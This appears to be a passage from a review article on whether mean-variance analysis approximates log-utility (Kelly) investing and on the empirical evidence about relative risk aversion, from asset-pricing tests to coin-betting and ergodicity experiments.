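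That difference doesn't matter in practice for daily trading. An investor who holds twice their wealth in the asset would be ruined if the price halved in a day, a fall of about 55 standard deviations. With annual trading, the same fall over a year is less than four standard deviations and has a probability of about 1 in 12,000 under the lognormal model. Real markets have fatter tails, so the actual risk is probably higher.

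Grauer (1986), in *Normality, Solvency, and Portfolio Choice*, studied investors with power utility who could borrow or lend at a safe rate and faced approximately normal returns. Without borrowing, their portfolios lay very close to the mean-variance frontier but often held a markedly different mix of risky assets, whether the portfolios were concentrated or widely diversified. The difference mattered once investors borrowed. Power-utility investors stayed solvent even when they borrowed more than supposedly less risk-averse mean-variance investors, who risked bankruptcy.

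Two portfolios with nearly the same mean and variance can have different worst outcomes, and borrowing magnifies the difference, so being close to the frontier is therefore not enough. Grauer found that power and mean-variance investors disagreed most when the power investors were the boldest, unless he required the mean-variance investors to remain solvent. He also found the greatest disagreement for the most cautious power investors when he approximated their utility with a quadratic function. He concluded that approximately normal returns do not imply the simple CAPM, in which everyone combines the same market portfolio with the safe asset.

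An earlier comparison, Grauer's *A Comparison of Growth Optimal and Mean Variance Investment Policies* (1981), found that growth-optimal portfolios were less diversified than portfolios with the highest Sharpe ratio and had much higher expected returns and volatility. This is a weaker objection to the approximation, because such portfolios may still be on the mean-variance frontier. A log investor who wants more risk than the tangency portfolio offers, and cannot borrow, has to concentrate on assets with high expected returns.

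### Efficient choices that lead to ruin

Hakansson's *Capital Growth and the Mean-Variance Approach to Portfolio Selection* (1971) found the mean-variance model "severely compromised" in several respects. One, which Pulley later cited, is that efficient choices can be disastrous over time. On the second bet above, for example, anyone who repeatedly stakes more than 0.685 of their wealth almost surely ends up with next to nothing, though every such stake is efficient in a single round.

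Thorp, who had published a similar example, agreed with Hakansson's conclusions but corrected some of the mathematics. Hakansson had claimed that wealth must grow without limit if the expected log return is positive in every round. Thorp replied that wealth can instead keep swinging between arbitrarily high and arbitrarily low levels. This can happen if the expected log returns shrink so quickly that their sum is finite, while the random gains and losses do not shrink. Repeating the same favorable bet at the same stake rules this out.

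Mean-variance efficiency also allows some choices that nobody would make. In an example of Thorp's, one security pays between 1 and 3 per unit invested and another pays between 10 and 100, with both payoffs uniformly distributed and perfectly correlated. Both securities are efficient because the second has a higher mean and a higher variance, even though its worst payoff is more than three times the first one's best. An investor who maximizes the mean minus half the variance would put only 6% of their wealth in the second security. Because the around-mean formula measures variance relative to expected wealth, it ranks the second security far above the first.

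Mean and variance are safer measures when investors apply them to the average compound return over many periods. *Compound-Return Mean-Variance Efficient Portfolios Never Risk Ruin* (Hakansson and Miller, 1975) proves that when the number of periods is large, portfolios that are efficient by this standard do not risk ruin in the short run or the long run. Investors with certain power utility functions choose approximately the same set of portfolios. For the second bet, the efficient stakes in the long-run limit range from 0 to 0.40, because a stake above 0.40 lowers average growth and makes it more variable. The quadratic rule's stake of 0.588 is therefore not efficient.

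### Quarterly and annual revision

Grauer and Hakansson (1993), in *On the Use of Mean-Variance and Quadratic Approximations*, tested how much the time between trades matters. They compared the optimal portfolios of investors with power utility with portfolios from a mean-variance approximation and a quadratic one. To estimate future returns, they treated the combinations of returns that assets earned in past periods as the possible outcomes of the next, a method called the empirical probability assessment approach.

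With quarterly revision, the mean-variance approximation matched the power investor's portfolios very well. With annual revision, the two often differed sharply, and the quadratic approximation did even worse. One would expect this pattern from Samuelson's theorem about small risks.

The table shows the effect for a log investor. The risky asset has a standard deviation of 20% a year, the safe asset has a return of zero, and each period has two equally likely outcomes. The last three columns give the recommended holding as a multiple of wealth.

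| Mean return per year | Revision | Exact log portfolio | Mean divided by variance | Quadratic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | quarterly | 1.01 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| 4% | annual | 1.04 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| 8% | quarterly | 2.08 | 2.00 | 1.92 |
| 8% | annual | 2.38 | 2.00 | 1.72 |

The gap widens as the investor revises the portfolio less often and as the asset becomes attractive enough to justify borrowing. The quadratic rule is always further from the exact answer than the variance rule, as Grauer and Hakansson also found. Both rules invest too little here because no outcome comes close to ruining the investor. They invest far too much when the asset has the same mean and variance but loses 52% one year in ten, as in the earlier example.

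The way Grauer and Hakansson estimated returns also limits what we can conclude from the quarterly result. An investor who treats past returns as the only possible ones will borrow as if no future period could be worse than the worst past one. So if the history contains no crash, any method will look safer than it is.

### Options and hedges

In a 1994 study, W. Hlawitschka found that mean-variance approximations did quite well for portfolios of ten call options, which give their owner the right to buy a stock at a fixed price. Each portfolio also held 10% in Treasury securities to avoid default. Markowitz cites the study in his 2012 survey as evidence against the common assumption among investors that options make mean-variance analysis unusable because their returns are far from normal and are not a straight-line function of the returns on the rest of the portfolio.

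The accuracy of the approximation depends on both the number of calls and the Treasury securities. Suppose a call pays three times its price with probability 0.4 and otherwise expires worthless, and an investor puts 90% of their wealth in calls and 10% in Treasury securities that earn nothing. With a single call, the expected log return is −0.97, while the around-mean formula gives −0.46. With ten independent calls, the expected log return is 0.088 and the formula gives 0.103, which is a reasonable approximation.

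If the investor instead puts everything in the ten calls, there is a 0.6% chance that all of them expire worthless. The expected log return is then minus infinity, but the formula gives 0.107, slightly more than before. Calls on real stocks also diversify less than in this example, because they tend to expire worthless together when the market falls. The earlier finding for ten calls supports the approximation for portfolios with a floor under their value. In *Optimal Portfolio Allocation under Higher Moments*, Jondeau and Rockinger (2006) similarly conclude that the mean-variance criterion works well when returns depart moderately from normality but may be ineffective when the departure is large.

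Thorp wrote that the approximation "breaks down badly" in some practical settings, including his own business, convertible hedging. A convertible hedge combines a security that its owner can exchange for stock with an opposite position in the stock. His example used warrants, which resemble long-lived call options issued by the company. He estimated that over a year the warrants had an expected return of 34.8% and a standard deviation of 92%, against 10.5% and 52% for the stock, with a correlation of 0.99. The institution he described bought warrants worth about 14% of its assets and sold short stock worth about 20%.

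A mean-variance investor with risk aversion 1, who multiplies the expected returns by the inverse of the covariance matrix, would take a very different position, buying warrants worth 9.7 times their wealth and selling short stock worth 16.7 times their wealth. If the correlation were 0.98 instead of 0.99, both figures would fall by about half. Thorp assumed that the warrant price would stay at half the stock price until the stock reached 44. If the stock rose by 10% from 40 while the warrant price did not move, the investor would lose 167% of their wealth. The comparison isn't exact because the institution also took account of its other positions, but the mean-variance position is so large because the calculation treats a correlation of 0.99 as reliable protection.

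### Subsistence farming

Most tests of the approximation use financial securities. *Rational Mean-Variance Decisions for Subsistence Farmers* (1992) instead considers farmers choosing which crops and other activities to combine. The paper accepts that an appropriate quadratic function can approximate expected utility very closely, but argues that earlier work paid too little attention to differences among approximations. Farmers' risks are large, and their expected gains or losses are probably far from zero, so advice based on the wrong quadratic function could substantially reduce their welfare.

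Any formula centered on current wealth becomes inaccurate when the expected gain is large. For example, a farmer with log utility might choose between a crop that is certain to double his grain and one that is certain to triple it, for net returns of 1 and 2. The around-zero formula, R − R²/2, gives 0.5 for doubling the grain and 0 for tripling it, so it ranks the smaller harvest higher. The around-mean formula is exact here because neither crop is risky. The choice of formula makes little difference for monthly stock returns, but it can reverse the ranking over periods long enough for large expected gains.

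The farmer also can't easily take the steps that improve the approximation in financial markets. A planted field can't be rebalanced halfway through the season, a local drought damages all the fields at once, and few subsistence farmers have a safe asset they could hold to reduce their risk. Because a bad harvest may leave a family close to the minimum it needs to survive, its utility falls steeply well before the harvest reaches zero.

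### Final wealth over many periods

Frequent trading improves the approximation only if the investor applies the mean-variance criterion to each short period. Zhao and Ziemba, in *Mean-Variance versus Expected Utility in Dynamic Investment Analysis*, compare this approach with that of an investor who trades continuously but minimizes the variance of final wealth for a chosen expected value. A log investor's portfolio is mean-variance efficient at every instant but, as noted earlier, the investor's final wealth is not.

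The two investors differ in how their final wealth varies across states of the world. Let ξ be today's price of one unit of money paid in a state, divided by the probability of that state. It is high in bad times, when money is scarce. The log investor's final wealth is initial wealth divided by ξ, so it is always positive. The variance-minimizing investor's final wealth is a constant minus a multiple of ξ, so it becomes negative if times are bad enough.

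Zhao and Ziemba apply this to the S&P 500, using data from August 1999 to August 2000. They assume a safe rate of 5%, an expected index return of 10.1% a year and a standard deviation of 21.2%. Over one year, the mean-variance investor is most likely to finish ahead of the log investor by aiming for an expected gain of 13.9%, which gives a probability above 70%.

Their formulas also imply that in a median year, when the index gains about 8%, the mean-variance investor gains 18% and the log investor gains 8%. If the index falls 30%, the log investor loses 34% and the mean-variance investor loses 73%. If it falls 40%, the log investor loses 45%, while the mean-variance investor loses everything and owes a further 18% of initial wealth. The mean-variance investor loses more because their strategy puts a larger share of wealth at risk as wealth falls, to try to reach the target.

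Zhao and Ziemba regard the possibility of unlimited losses as a critical problem with the mean-variance approach. They propose requiring final wealth to stay above a floor. The investor can meet this requirement by putting part of their wealth into a mean-variance strategy and the rest into put options on the growth-optimal portfolio, which pay out when that portfolio falls below a set value.

### Borrowing limits and frequent trading

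Defenders of mean-variance analysis reply that sensible investors avoid these cases. Markowitz accepts Grauer's finding that the approximation may do poorly for highly leveraged portfolios, and notes that the CAPM permits such portfolios because it assumes everyone can borrow freely. He advises, "Don't highly leverage on the basis of any model or process," citing Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund that relied on price relationships that were bound to hold eventually. When those relationships temporarily failed, the fund had borrowed too much to wait for them to recover.

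The reply is strongest for diversified portfolios without borrowing. Markowitz counts Ederington's test on 10,000 artificial years among the studies that generally support the approximation. An artificial year can repeat the same bad quarter, so it can be much worse than any real year. But it cannot contain a quarter worse than those on record, and a fund that doesn't borrow would need an extraordinary run of the worst recorded quarters to lose nearly all its value.

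A ban on borrowing would also protect the investor facing a 52% loss one year in ten. Under both rules, the investor would then put all their wealth in the asset. This is close to what the log investor would choose without the ban, and the growth rate would be 4.98% a year instead of 4.99%. A limit that only prevented bankruptcy would allow investing up to 1.92 times wealth. The quadratic rule's choice of 1.72 is within that limit but still leads to ruin in the long run.

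The limit provides the protection, and the investor has to set it using information that mean and variance do not contain. *Traditional Optimization is Not Optimal for Leverage-Averse Investors* (Jacobs and Levy, 2013) argues that mean-variance optimization gives little guidance on where to set a leverage limit. The paper proposes a separate penalty for leverage to reflect risks such as margin calls, which can force borrowers to sell at bad prices. Log utility penalizes borrowing automatically if the investor's estimated distribution includes the worst outcomes, but it accounts for forced sales only if the investor includes them in the estimates.

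Frequent revision works only if prices move slowly enough for the investor to trade. Suppose the 52% fall happens in twelve equal monthly steps of 5.9%. An investor who resets their holding to twice their wealth after each step ends the year with 22% of their initial wealth, so they avoid bankruptcy. If the whole fall happens overnight, they lose 104% of their wealth, however often they had planned to trade.

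## Whether investors and markets behave as if utility were logarithmic

A mean-variance rule can reproduce a log investor's portfolio whether or not anyone has log utility. Economists have looked for evidence of log utility in security prices, estimates of people's relative risk aversion, and betting experiments.

### How log investors would price securities

Suppose the market portfolio is growth-optimal, as it would be in Rubinstein's equilibrium if everyone had pure log utility and the same beliefs. Let Gₘ be the market's gross return and Gⱼ the gross return of security j. An investor who holds the market and moves a small fraction e of their wealth into security j has an expected log return of E[ln(Gₘ + e(Gⱼ − Gₘ))]. The slope of this expression at e = 0 is E[Gⱼ/Gₘ] − 1. If it were positive, the investor would gain by buying a little more of the security, and if it were negative, by selling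 some. The market can therefore be growth-optimal only if, for every security,

E[Gⱼ/Gₘ] = 1.

A safe asset with gross return F obeys the same rule, so E[1/Gₘ] = 1/F. The expected value of a product is the product of the expected values plus the covariance, so the rule for security j becomes E[Gⱼ]/F + Cov(Gⱼ, 1/Gₘ) = 1. Rearranged, this gives the risk premium:

E[Gⱼ] − F = F × Cov(Gⱼ, −1/Gₘ).

The CAPM has the same form, with Gₘ in place of −1/Gₘ and a different multiplier. Both quantities rise with the market, but −1/Gₘ falls much more steeply in a crash, so log investors will pay more than CAPM investors for crash protection.

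Suppose the market loses half its value with probability 0.1, stays level with probability 0.6 and gains 50% with probability 0.3, while the safe asset has a return of zero. A security pays 1 in the crash, 0.8 in the boom and nothing otherwise. Its payoff has a positive covariance with the market, so the CAPM prices it at 0.30, for an expected return of 13%. Investors with log utility value the crash payment so highly that they pay 0.36 and accept an expected return of −6%.

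### Tests on American stocks

Roll (1973), in *Evidence on the "Growth-Optimum" Model*, tested the rule on stocks from the New York and American exchanges between 1962 and 1969. If the market is growth-optimal, the average of Gⱼ/Gₘ should be the same for every stock apart from chance. Analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would produce, supported the model well. Roll also estimated returns and risk premiums under the growth-optimal model and the CAPM and compared their relationship across stocks with each theory's prediction, but could not distinguish the two models. Roll noted that when returns are highly skewed, as in the example above, the models can disagree about whether a security earns a positive risk premium.

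Fama and MacBeth (1974), in *Long-Term Growth in a Short-Term Market*, tested whether investors who maximize long-run growth dominate the market. They used New York Stock Exchange data and Hotelling's T-squared test, which compares a whole set of averages with their predicted values at once, and could not reject this hypothesis. They also found evidence that growth-optimal portfolios are riskier than the market portfolio. If that is right, the typical investor is more cautious than a log investor, and the hypothesis is false.

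Failing to reject the hypothesis that the market is growth-optimal is weak evidence for it, because stock returns are so noisy. Suppose stocks earn 6% a year more than the safe asset, with a standard deviation of 20%. A log investor would then hold about 1.5 times their wealth in stocks, so the market would not be growth-optimal, and the average of F/Gₘ would be about 0.98 instead of 1. That ratio varies by about 20% from year to year, so researchers would need several hundred years of data to be reasonably sure that its average is below 1.

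Telling log pricing apart from the CAPM is harder still. For monthly market returns between −10% and +10%, −1/Gₘ ranges over about 0.2 but stays within about 0.01 of the straight line Gₘ − 2. Log investors would accept a slightly lower expected return than the CAPM predicts on a stock that gains an extra 1% whenever the market moves 10% in either direction. If monthly market returns are symmetric, with a standard deviation of 4.5% and a kurtosis of 5, the difference is about 0.002 percentage points a month. Over Roll's eight years, the average monthly return of a stock with a standard deviation of 8% has a standard error of 0.8 points, about 500 times as large. The closeness of −1/Gₘ to a straight line also explains Pulley's result that log and mean-variance investors want nearly the same portfolio at given prices, so the prices at which they are willing to hold the whole market are nearly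 the same too.

In *Beta in Linear Risk Tolerance Economies* (1985), Grauer used real return distributions to calculate expected returns in economies where investors have power utility. He plotted them against each security's market beta, which is its covariance with the market divided by the market's variance. The plots looked very much like those from empirical tests of the CAPM, although beta is not the correct measure of risk in such an economy. A researcher who finds the usual pattern in real data therefore can't tell which kind of investor produced it.

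Theory might help where the data can't decide. Grauer (1978), in *The Inference of Tastes and Beliefs from Bond and Stock Market Data*, argued that in a one-period model with limited liability, the CAPM is consistent with expected utility only if everyone has quadratic utility, which hardly anyone considers plausible. Bounded elliptical returns are an exception. The argument still counts in favor of the family of utility functions that includes the logarithm, but it gives no reason to prefer the logarithm to the others.

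All these tests also need the return on the market portfolio, which in principle includes houses, bonds and future wages. In practice, researchers use a stock index. Roll (1977) pointed out that different indexes can lead to quite different conclusions, even though most reasonable ones are highly correlated with one another and with the true market. A stock index may satisfy the log pricing rule when the true market does not, or the reverse.

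Even decisive evidence for the log rule would not determine how an individual should invest. If investors with log utility set prices, the market's risk premium would roughly equal its variance. Someone with a relative risk aversion of 4 should then put about a quarter of their wealth in the market and the rest in the safe asset.

### Risk aversion and patience about consumption

When people choose how much to consume at each date, log utility implies that their relative risk aversion and their elasticity of intertemporal substitution are both 1. The elasticity is the percentage by which people raise their planned consumption growth when the gross interest rate rises by 1%. Giovannini and Weil (1989), in *Risk Aversion and Intertemporal Substitution in the Capital Asset Pricing Model*, used a newer family of preferences in which the two numbers can differ.

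Relative risk aversion and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution affect different decisions. If relative risk aversion is 1, investors choose their portfolios myopically and the rule E[Gⱼ/Gₘ] = 1 holds, whatever the elasticity. If the elasticity is 1, people consume a constant fraction of their wealth, whatever their risk aversion. Roll's test of the pricing rule is therefore a test of unit risk aversion only, and an economy could satisfy the rule exactly without anyone having log utility over time.

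Giovannini and Weil studied the 379 companies that stayed listed on the New York Stock Exchange from January 1959 to May 1987. They related each stock's average excess return, as a multiple of the market's, to its market beta and its consumption beta, which measures how closely the stock follows consumption growth. If relative risk aversion is 1, only the market beta should matter. Its coefficient was 0.89 (standard error 0.12), and the consumption beta's was 0.07 (standard error 0.06). If the elasticity of intertemporal substitution were also 1, consumption would move in step with wealth and each stock's two betas would be equal, but market beta rose by only 0.23 for each extra unit of consumption beta. They concluded that the data are consistent with a risk aversion of 1 but not with an elasticity of 1.

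The finding about risk aversion is weaker than it looks, because by their formula the weight on the consumption beta can be close to zero even when relative risk aversion is far from 1. Suppose consumption growth rises by 0.05 percentage points for each extra point of market return. A relative risk aversion of 5 and an elasticity of intertemporal substitution of 2 then imply a weight of −0.02, which this regression can't distinguish from zero. With an elasticity of one third, the weight would be −0.43, which the regression does rule out. Their direct estimate of relative risk aversion was 5.85 with a standard error of 3.43, which doesn't exclude 1 or 10.

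In *Time-Series Tests of a Non-Expected-Utility Model of Asset Pricing* (1989), Giovannini and Jorion used monthly data on five American industry indexes and the overall market from 1953 to 1987. They estimated relative risk aversion at 8.3 or 14.1, depending on how they modeled consumption growth, but both estimates were too imprecise to rule out any value of interest.

### The equity premium puzzle

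Rajnish Mehra and Edward Prescott compared American stock returns with consumption growth from 1889 to 1978. After inflation, stocks returned about 7% a year and safe short-term debt about 0.8%, an equity premium of roughly 6.2 percentage points. Consumption growth averaged 1.8% a year, with a standard deviation of 3.6%.

In Mehra and Prescott's 1985 model, stocks are a claim on total consumption, and a single investor with power utility sets the prices. The equity premium is then approximately relative risk aversion times the variance of consumption growth, which is 0.0013. Log utility has a relative risk aversion of 1, so it gives a premium of 0.13 percentage points. Matching the observed premium would take a relative risk aversion of almost 50.

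High risk aversion also raises the safe interest rate, because people whose marginal utility declines sharply want to borrow against a richer future. With a relative risk aversion of 10 and consumption growth of 1.8%, the safe rate would be more than 11%. When Mehra and Prescott allowed relative risk aversion of up to 10 and a safe rate of up to 4%, the largest premium their model could produce was 0.35 percentage points. The gap between this figure and the observed premium is the equity premium puzzle.

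The same returns imply much lower risk aversion if investors' risk is measured by their portfolios. The standard deviation of stock returns was about 16.5%, so the usual mean-variance formula gives a relative risk aversion of about 2.3 for someone who held only stocks and 4.5 for someone who held half their wealth in stocks. Consumption-based estimates are much higher because consumption is far less volatile than stock prices, contrary to what the pure log model predicts.

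In 1975, Irwin Friend and Marshall Blume applied the portfolio method to survey data on American households' assets. They concluded that relative risk aversion was roughly constant across levels of wealth, as it is under power utility, including log utility. They put its average well above 1, the value for log utility, and probably above 2, so the households were more cautious than log investors.

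David Brown and Michael Gibbons reached a conclusion more favorable to log utility in 1985. They used market returns in place of consumption data, which is valid if consumption is a constant fraction of wealth, and found log utility consistent with returns from 1926 to 1981. The estimate is again imprecise. With 56 years of data and a standard deviation of 20% a year, the standard error of the average premium is 2.7 points, which makes the standard error of estimated risk aversion about 0.7. Even an estimate of 2 would not have excluded 1, the value for log utility.

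### Labor supply

People also reveal how quickly their marginal utility declines when they decide how much to work. A worker with power utility who spends everything they earn consumes wL, where w is the wage and L is hours worked. The benefit of working one more hour is w × (wL)^(−g), or w^(1−g) × L^(−g). A pay rise increases this benefit if g is below 1 and reduces it if g is above 1. With log utility (g = 1), the benefit doesn't change, so the worker keeps the same hours. If g is 5 and the disutility of an extra hour rises with the square of hours worked, a 10% pay rise makes the worker cut their hours by about 5%.

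In 2006, Raj Chetty applied this logic to 33 studies of labor supply, allowing for the possibility that people value consumption differently when they work more. He obtained an average relative risk aversion of about 1. For risk aversion to exceed 2, pay rises would have to reduce work more sharply than any of those studies had found.

Labor and finance data disagree partly because they measure different things. Estimates from stock prices attribute the entire equity premium to risk aversion, so they are too high if part of the premium comes from good luck in the American record, fear of disasters that did not happen or the cost of owning stocks. Decisions about how many hours to work need not involve risk. They show how fast marginal utility falls as consumption rises, which also determines risk aversion under expected utility. If risk aversion is separate from this rate of decline, as in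 Giovannini and Weil's model, a person can respond to wages like someone with log utility and still hold a cautious portfolio.

### What a thousand estimates add up to

*Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collects 1,021 estimates of risk aversion from 92 studies that relate asset returns to consumption and separate risk aversion from intertemporal substitution. The estimates averaged 7.5 in economics journals and 45 in finance journals, according to the 2022 working paper version, *People Are Less Risk-Averse than Economists Think*.

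Elminejad and colleagues argue that publication bias explains much of this. An imprecise study can produce an estimate far too high or far too low. A negative estimate implies that people like risk, so researchers look for a mistake or try another specification. An estimate of 30 is just as wrong if the true value is 2, but researchers have no obvious upper limit to make them suspicious. The published average therefore exceeds the true one, and the least precise studies overstate risk aversion most. After correcting for the bias, they put average relative risk aversion at about 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

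The corrections depend heavily on the method. Five nonlinear techniques gave finance averages of 0.6, 2.4, 2.5, 6.1 and 11.2. They consider the technique that gave 0.6 conceptually superior for this purpose because it doesn't assume that precision is unrelated to the size of the estimate. The same technique gave 0.4 for economics. They distrust the technique that gave 11.2 because the data failed a test of its assumptions. The division between the two fields is also crude, as it depends on which journal published each study.

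They write that the corrected average of about 1 for economics does not support log utility, because the average elasticity of intertemporal substitution is around one third. For finance, they find power utility with a relative risk aversion of 3 more consistent with the evidence, since it fits both the estimates of risk aversion and the elasticity. Studies of stockholders tend to find lower risk aversion than studies of the whole population. If those findings are right, the people whose choices most affect stock prices are closer to the log investor than the average consumer is.

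Economists who build models seem to pay little attention to these estimates. Elminejad and colleagues also gathered 446 values of relative risk aversion that 200 studies had assumed rather than estimated. The most common assumed value was 10, while the most common estimate was 1. Many of the 200 studies simply cited Mehra and Prescott's upper limit.

An average of this kind summarizes people's tastes, so it can't show how risk-averse a rational person should be. Samuelson's investor with a relative risk aversion of 2 is not making a mistake by betting less than the Kelly fraction, even if everyone else has a relative risk aversion of 1. An estimate near 1 would make log utility a convenient default for an adviser who knew nothing about a client, but asking the client would be better.

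### Betting on a biased coin

In experiments, researchers can set the odds, so they don't have to guess what people believed. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. Most were economics and finance students or young finance professionals. They were told that the coin would land heads 60% of the time. Players could bet any part of their balance on either side and keep what they had at the end, up to $250. They learned of this limit only when a bet could reach it.

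The Kelly fraction for this coin is 20%. In Haghani and Dewey's simulations, players who staked a constant fraction of their money, between 10% and 20%, reached the limit about 95% of the time. Only 21% of the real players reached it, and 28% went bust. Eighteen people staked everything on a single flip, and 41 bet on tails at least once. Players who often bet on tails were more likely to do so after a run of heads. Only five players had heard of the Kelly criterion, and knowing it barely helped two of them.

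The average stake was 15% of the player's balance, fairly close to the Kelly fraction. But Haghani and Dewey report that most players varied their stakes erratically and that some doubled up after losses. Someone who alternates between staking nothing and 30% also averages 15%, yet their wealth grows only about 40% as fast as that of someone who always stakes 15%. Doubt about the coin's odds probably doesn't explain the players' results. *Coin flip* analyzes a version in which the player is not told the exact odds, and finds that a player who learns them by Bayesian reasoning loses only about $1 of expected winnings under one plausible set of starting beliefs.

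The game is still a poor test of log utility, because log utility applies to a person's total wealth. A player with $50,000 in savings values the 250th dollar of winnings only 0.5% less than the first. That player is almost neutral toward risk over these sums, and should bet cautiously because winnings are capped and they could run out of money to bet with. Haghani and Dewey acknowledge both complications. Their results are strong evidence that untrained people don't follow a Kelly rule. But many people played badly by almost any standard, so the results aren't evidence that the logarithm is a better guide to playing well than other concave functions.

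In a 2019 presentation, *Edge & Endowment Insensitivity in Bet Sizing*, Atanasov, Dana and colleagues reported on 103 people who bet on coins with different probabilities of heads. For an even-money bet, the Kelly stake rises by one percentage point of the balance for each point of edge (the expected gain per dollar staked), but these players raised their stakes by only about a quarter of a point. They also staked a smaller share of their balance as it grew, whereas a log investor who counted only that balance as wealth would keep the share constant.

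A second group of 109 people saw a tip with the exact Kelly bet before every flip. Their stakes rose by about 0.68 points for each point of edge, which is much closer to the Kelly rule but still short of it. No power utility function fits the first group either, because the same player seems mildly risk-averse when the edge is small and far more risk-averse when it is large. Atanasov and colleagues conclude that risk preferences in this kind of betting are highly unstable.

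### Ergodicity economics

Ergodicity economics, a theory associated with the physicist Ole Peters, holds that people maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time, so their behavior depends on how their wealth grows. A quantity is ergodic if its average over time equals its average over possible outcomes. Suppose each flip of a fair coin either raises wealth by 50% or lowers it by 40%. Wealth then grows by 5% a round averaged over outcomes but shrinks by about 5% a round over time. A person who wants growth over time should refuse this bet, as a log investor would.

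If the same coin instead adds 500 or subtracts 400 whatever the player's wealth, a person who wants growth should accept the bet, as linear utility recommends. The same is true of Kelly's gambler who cannot reinvest his winnings. The theory therefore predicts that the same person will have a relative risk aversion of 0 when gains are additive and 1 when they are multiplicative. The usual form of expected utility theory allows any value but assumes that it is the same in both cases.

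Meder, Rabe and colleagues (2021), in *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, tested whether people's utility functions depend on how gambles change their wealth. On each of two days, 18 participants in Copenhagen received 1,000 Danish kroner, about $155, and watched abstract images change that amount. On one day each image added or subtracted a fixed sum, and on the other it multiplied wealth by a fixed factor. Participants then made 312 choices between gambles, each a fair coin toss between two of the images. At the end of the day, the experimenters applied the results of ten randomly drawn chosen gambles to the participant's money. Participants' utility functions were approximately linear on the additive day and approximately logarithmic on the multiplicative day. The theory that people maximize the growth rate of their wealth over time predicted their choices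 better than prospect theory or a fixed power utility function did.

In 2020, after an early version of the experiment had circulated, Jason Doctor, Peter Wakker and Tong Wang objected that it fitted a fixed utility function to choices in a situation that changes over time. They said that methods such as dynamic programming, which works backward from the final outcome to find the best choice at each earlier step, would have been more appropriate.

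Because of the method, a person with unchanging log utility would seem more risk-averse on the multiplicative day. Suppose a participant has log utility of the money they take home, has 1,000 kroner now and can count on gaining another 1,000 from later additive gambles. They will evaluate the current gamble with ln(1,000 + x), where x is their present wealth. This is generalized log utility with A = 1,000, so their relative risk aversion at x = 1,000 is ½. If later gambles instead multiply wealth, the logarithm turns the multiplication into an added constant, and relative risk aversion stays at 1. This difference explains the direction of the result, although risk aversion close to zero on the additive day would require later gains much larger than present wealth.

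Vanhoyweghen and colleagues, in *The influence of ergodicity on risk affinity of timed and non-timed respondents*, ran a similar comparison with and without a time limit. Participants were more risk-averse with multiplicative gambles only when they had to decide quickly. This is more consistent with people using an intuitive rule of thumb than with people calculating growth rates.

*Ergodicity transformations predict human decision-making under risk* (Skjold, Steinkamp and colleagues, 2026), which Peters co-wrote, reports the largest test so far. The researchers preregistered their design and analysis and tried to fix weaknesses that critics had found in the first experiment, such as differences between the two days in the wealth that participants could expect. Participants now saw their wealth change after every choice and were paid in proportion to their final total. The analysis covered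 58 people, each of whom made 160 choices per session. The researchers planned to stop once the evidence favored one theory over the other by a factor of at least 10, and it reached that threshold in favor of the growth-rate theory.

This makes the shift between additive and multiplicative gambles much more credible, but it doesn't fully answer Doctor, Wakker and Wang. The rival model assumed that each person's risk aversion parameter stayed the same in both sessions and applied to current game wealth. Skjold and colleagues describe this as one specific interpretation of expected utility theory. The model leaves out a person who has stable preferences about final wealth and looks ahead to later gambles, as in the example above.

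The finding also concerns a small game, not people's savings. A participant could earn at most 5,000 kroner, about $730, on top of a fixed fee. Someone with ordinary savings and log utility of total wealth would have little reason to be cautious over that amount in either session, and would come close to maximizing the average payout. People who were cautious in the multiplicative session gave up some average payout for a better typical result. The experiment measured only their choices, so it cannot show whether that trade suited their goals.
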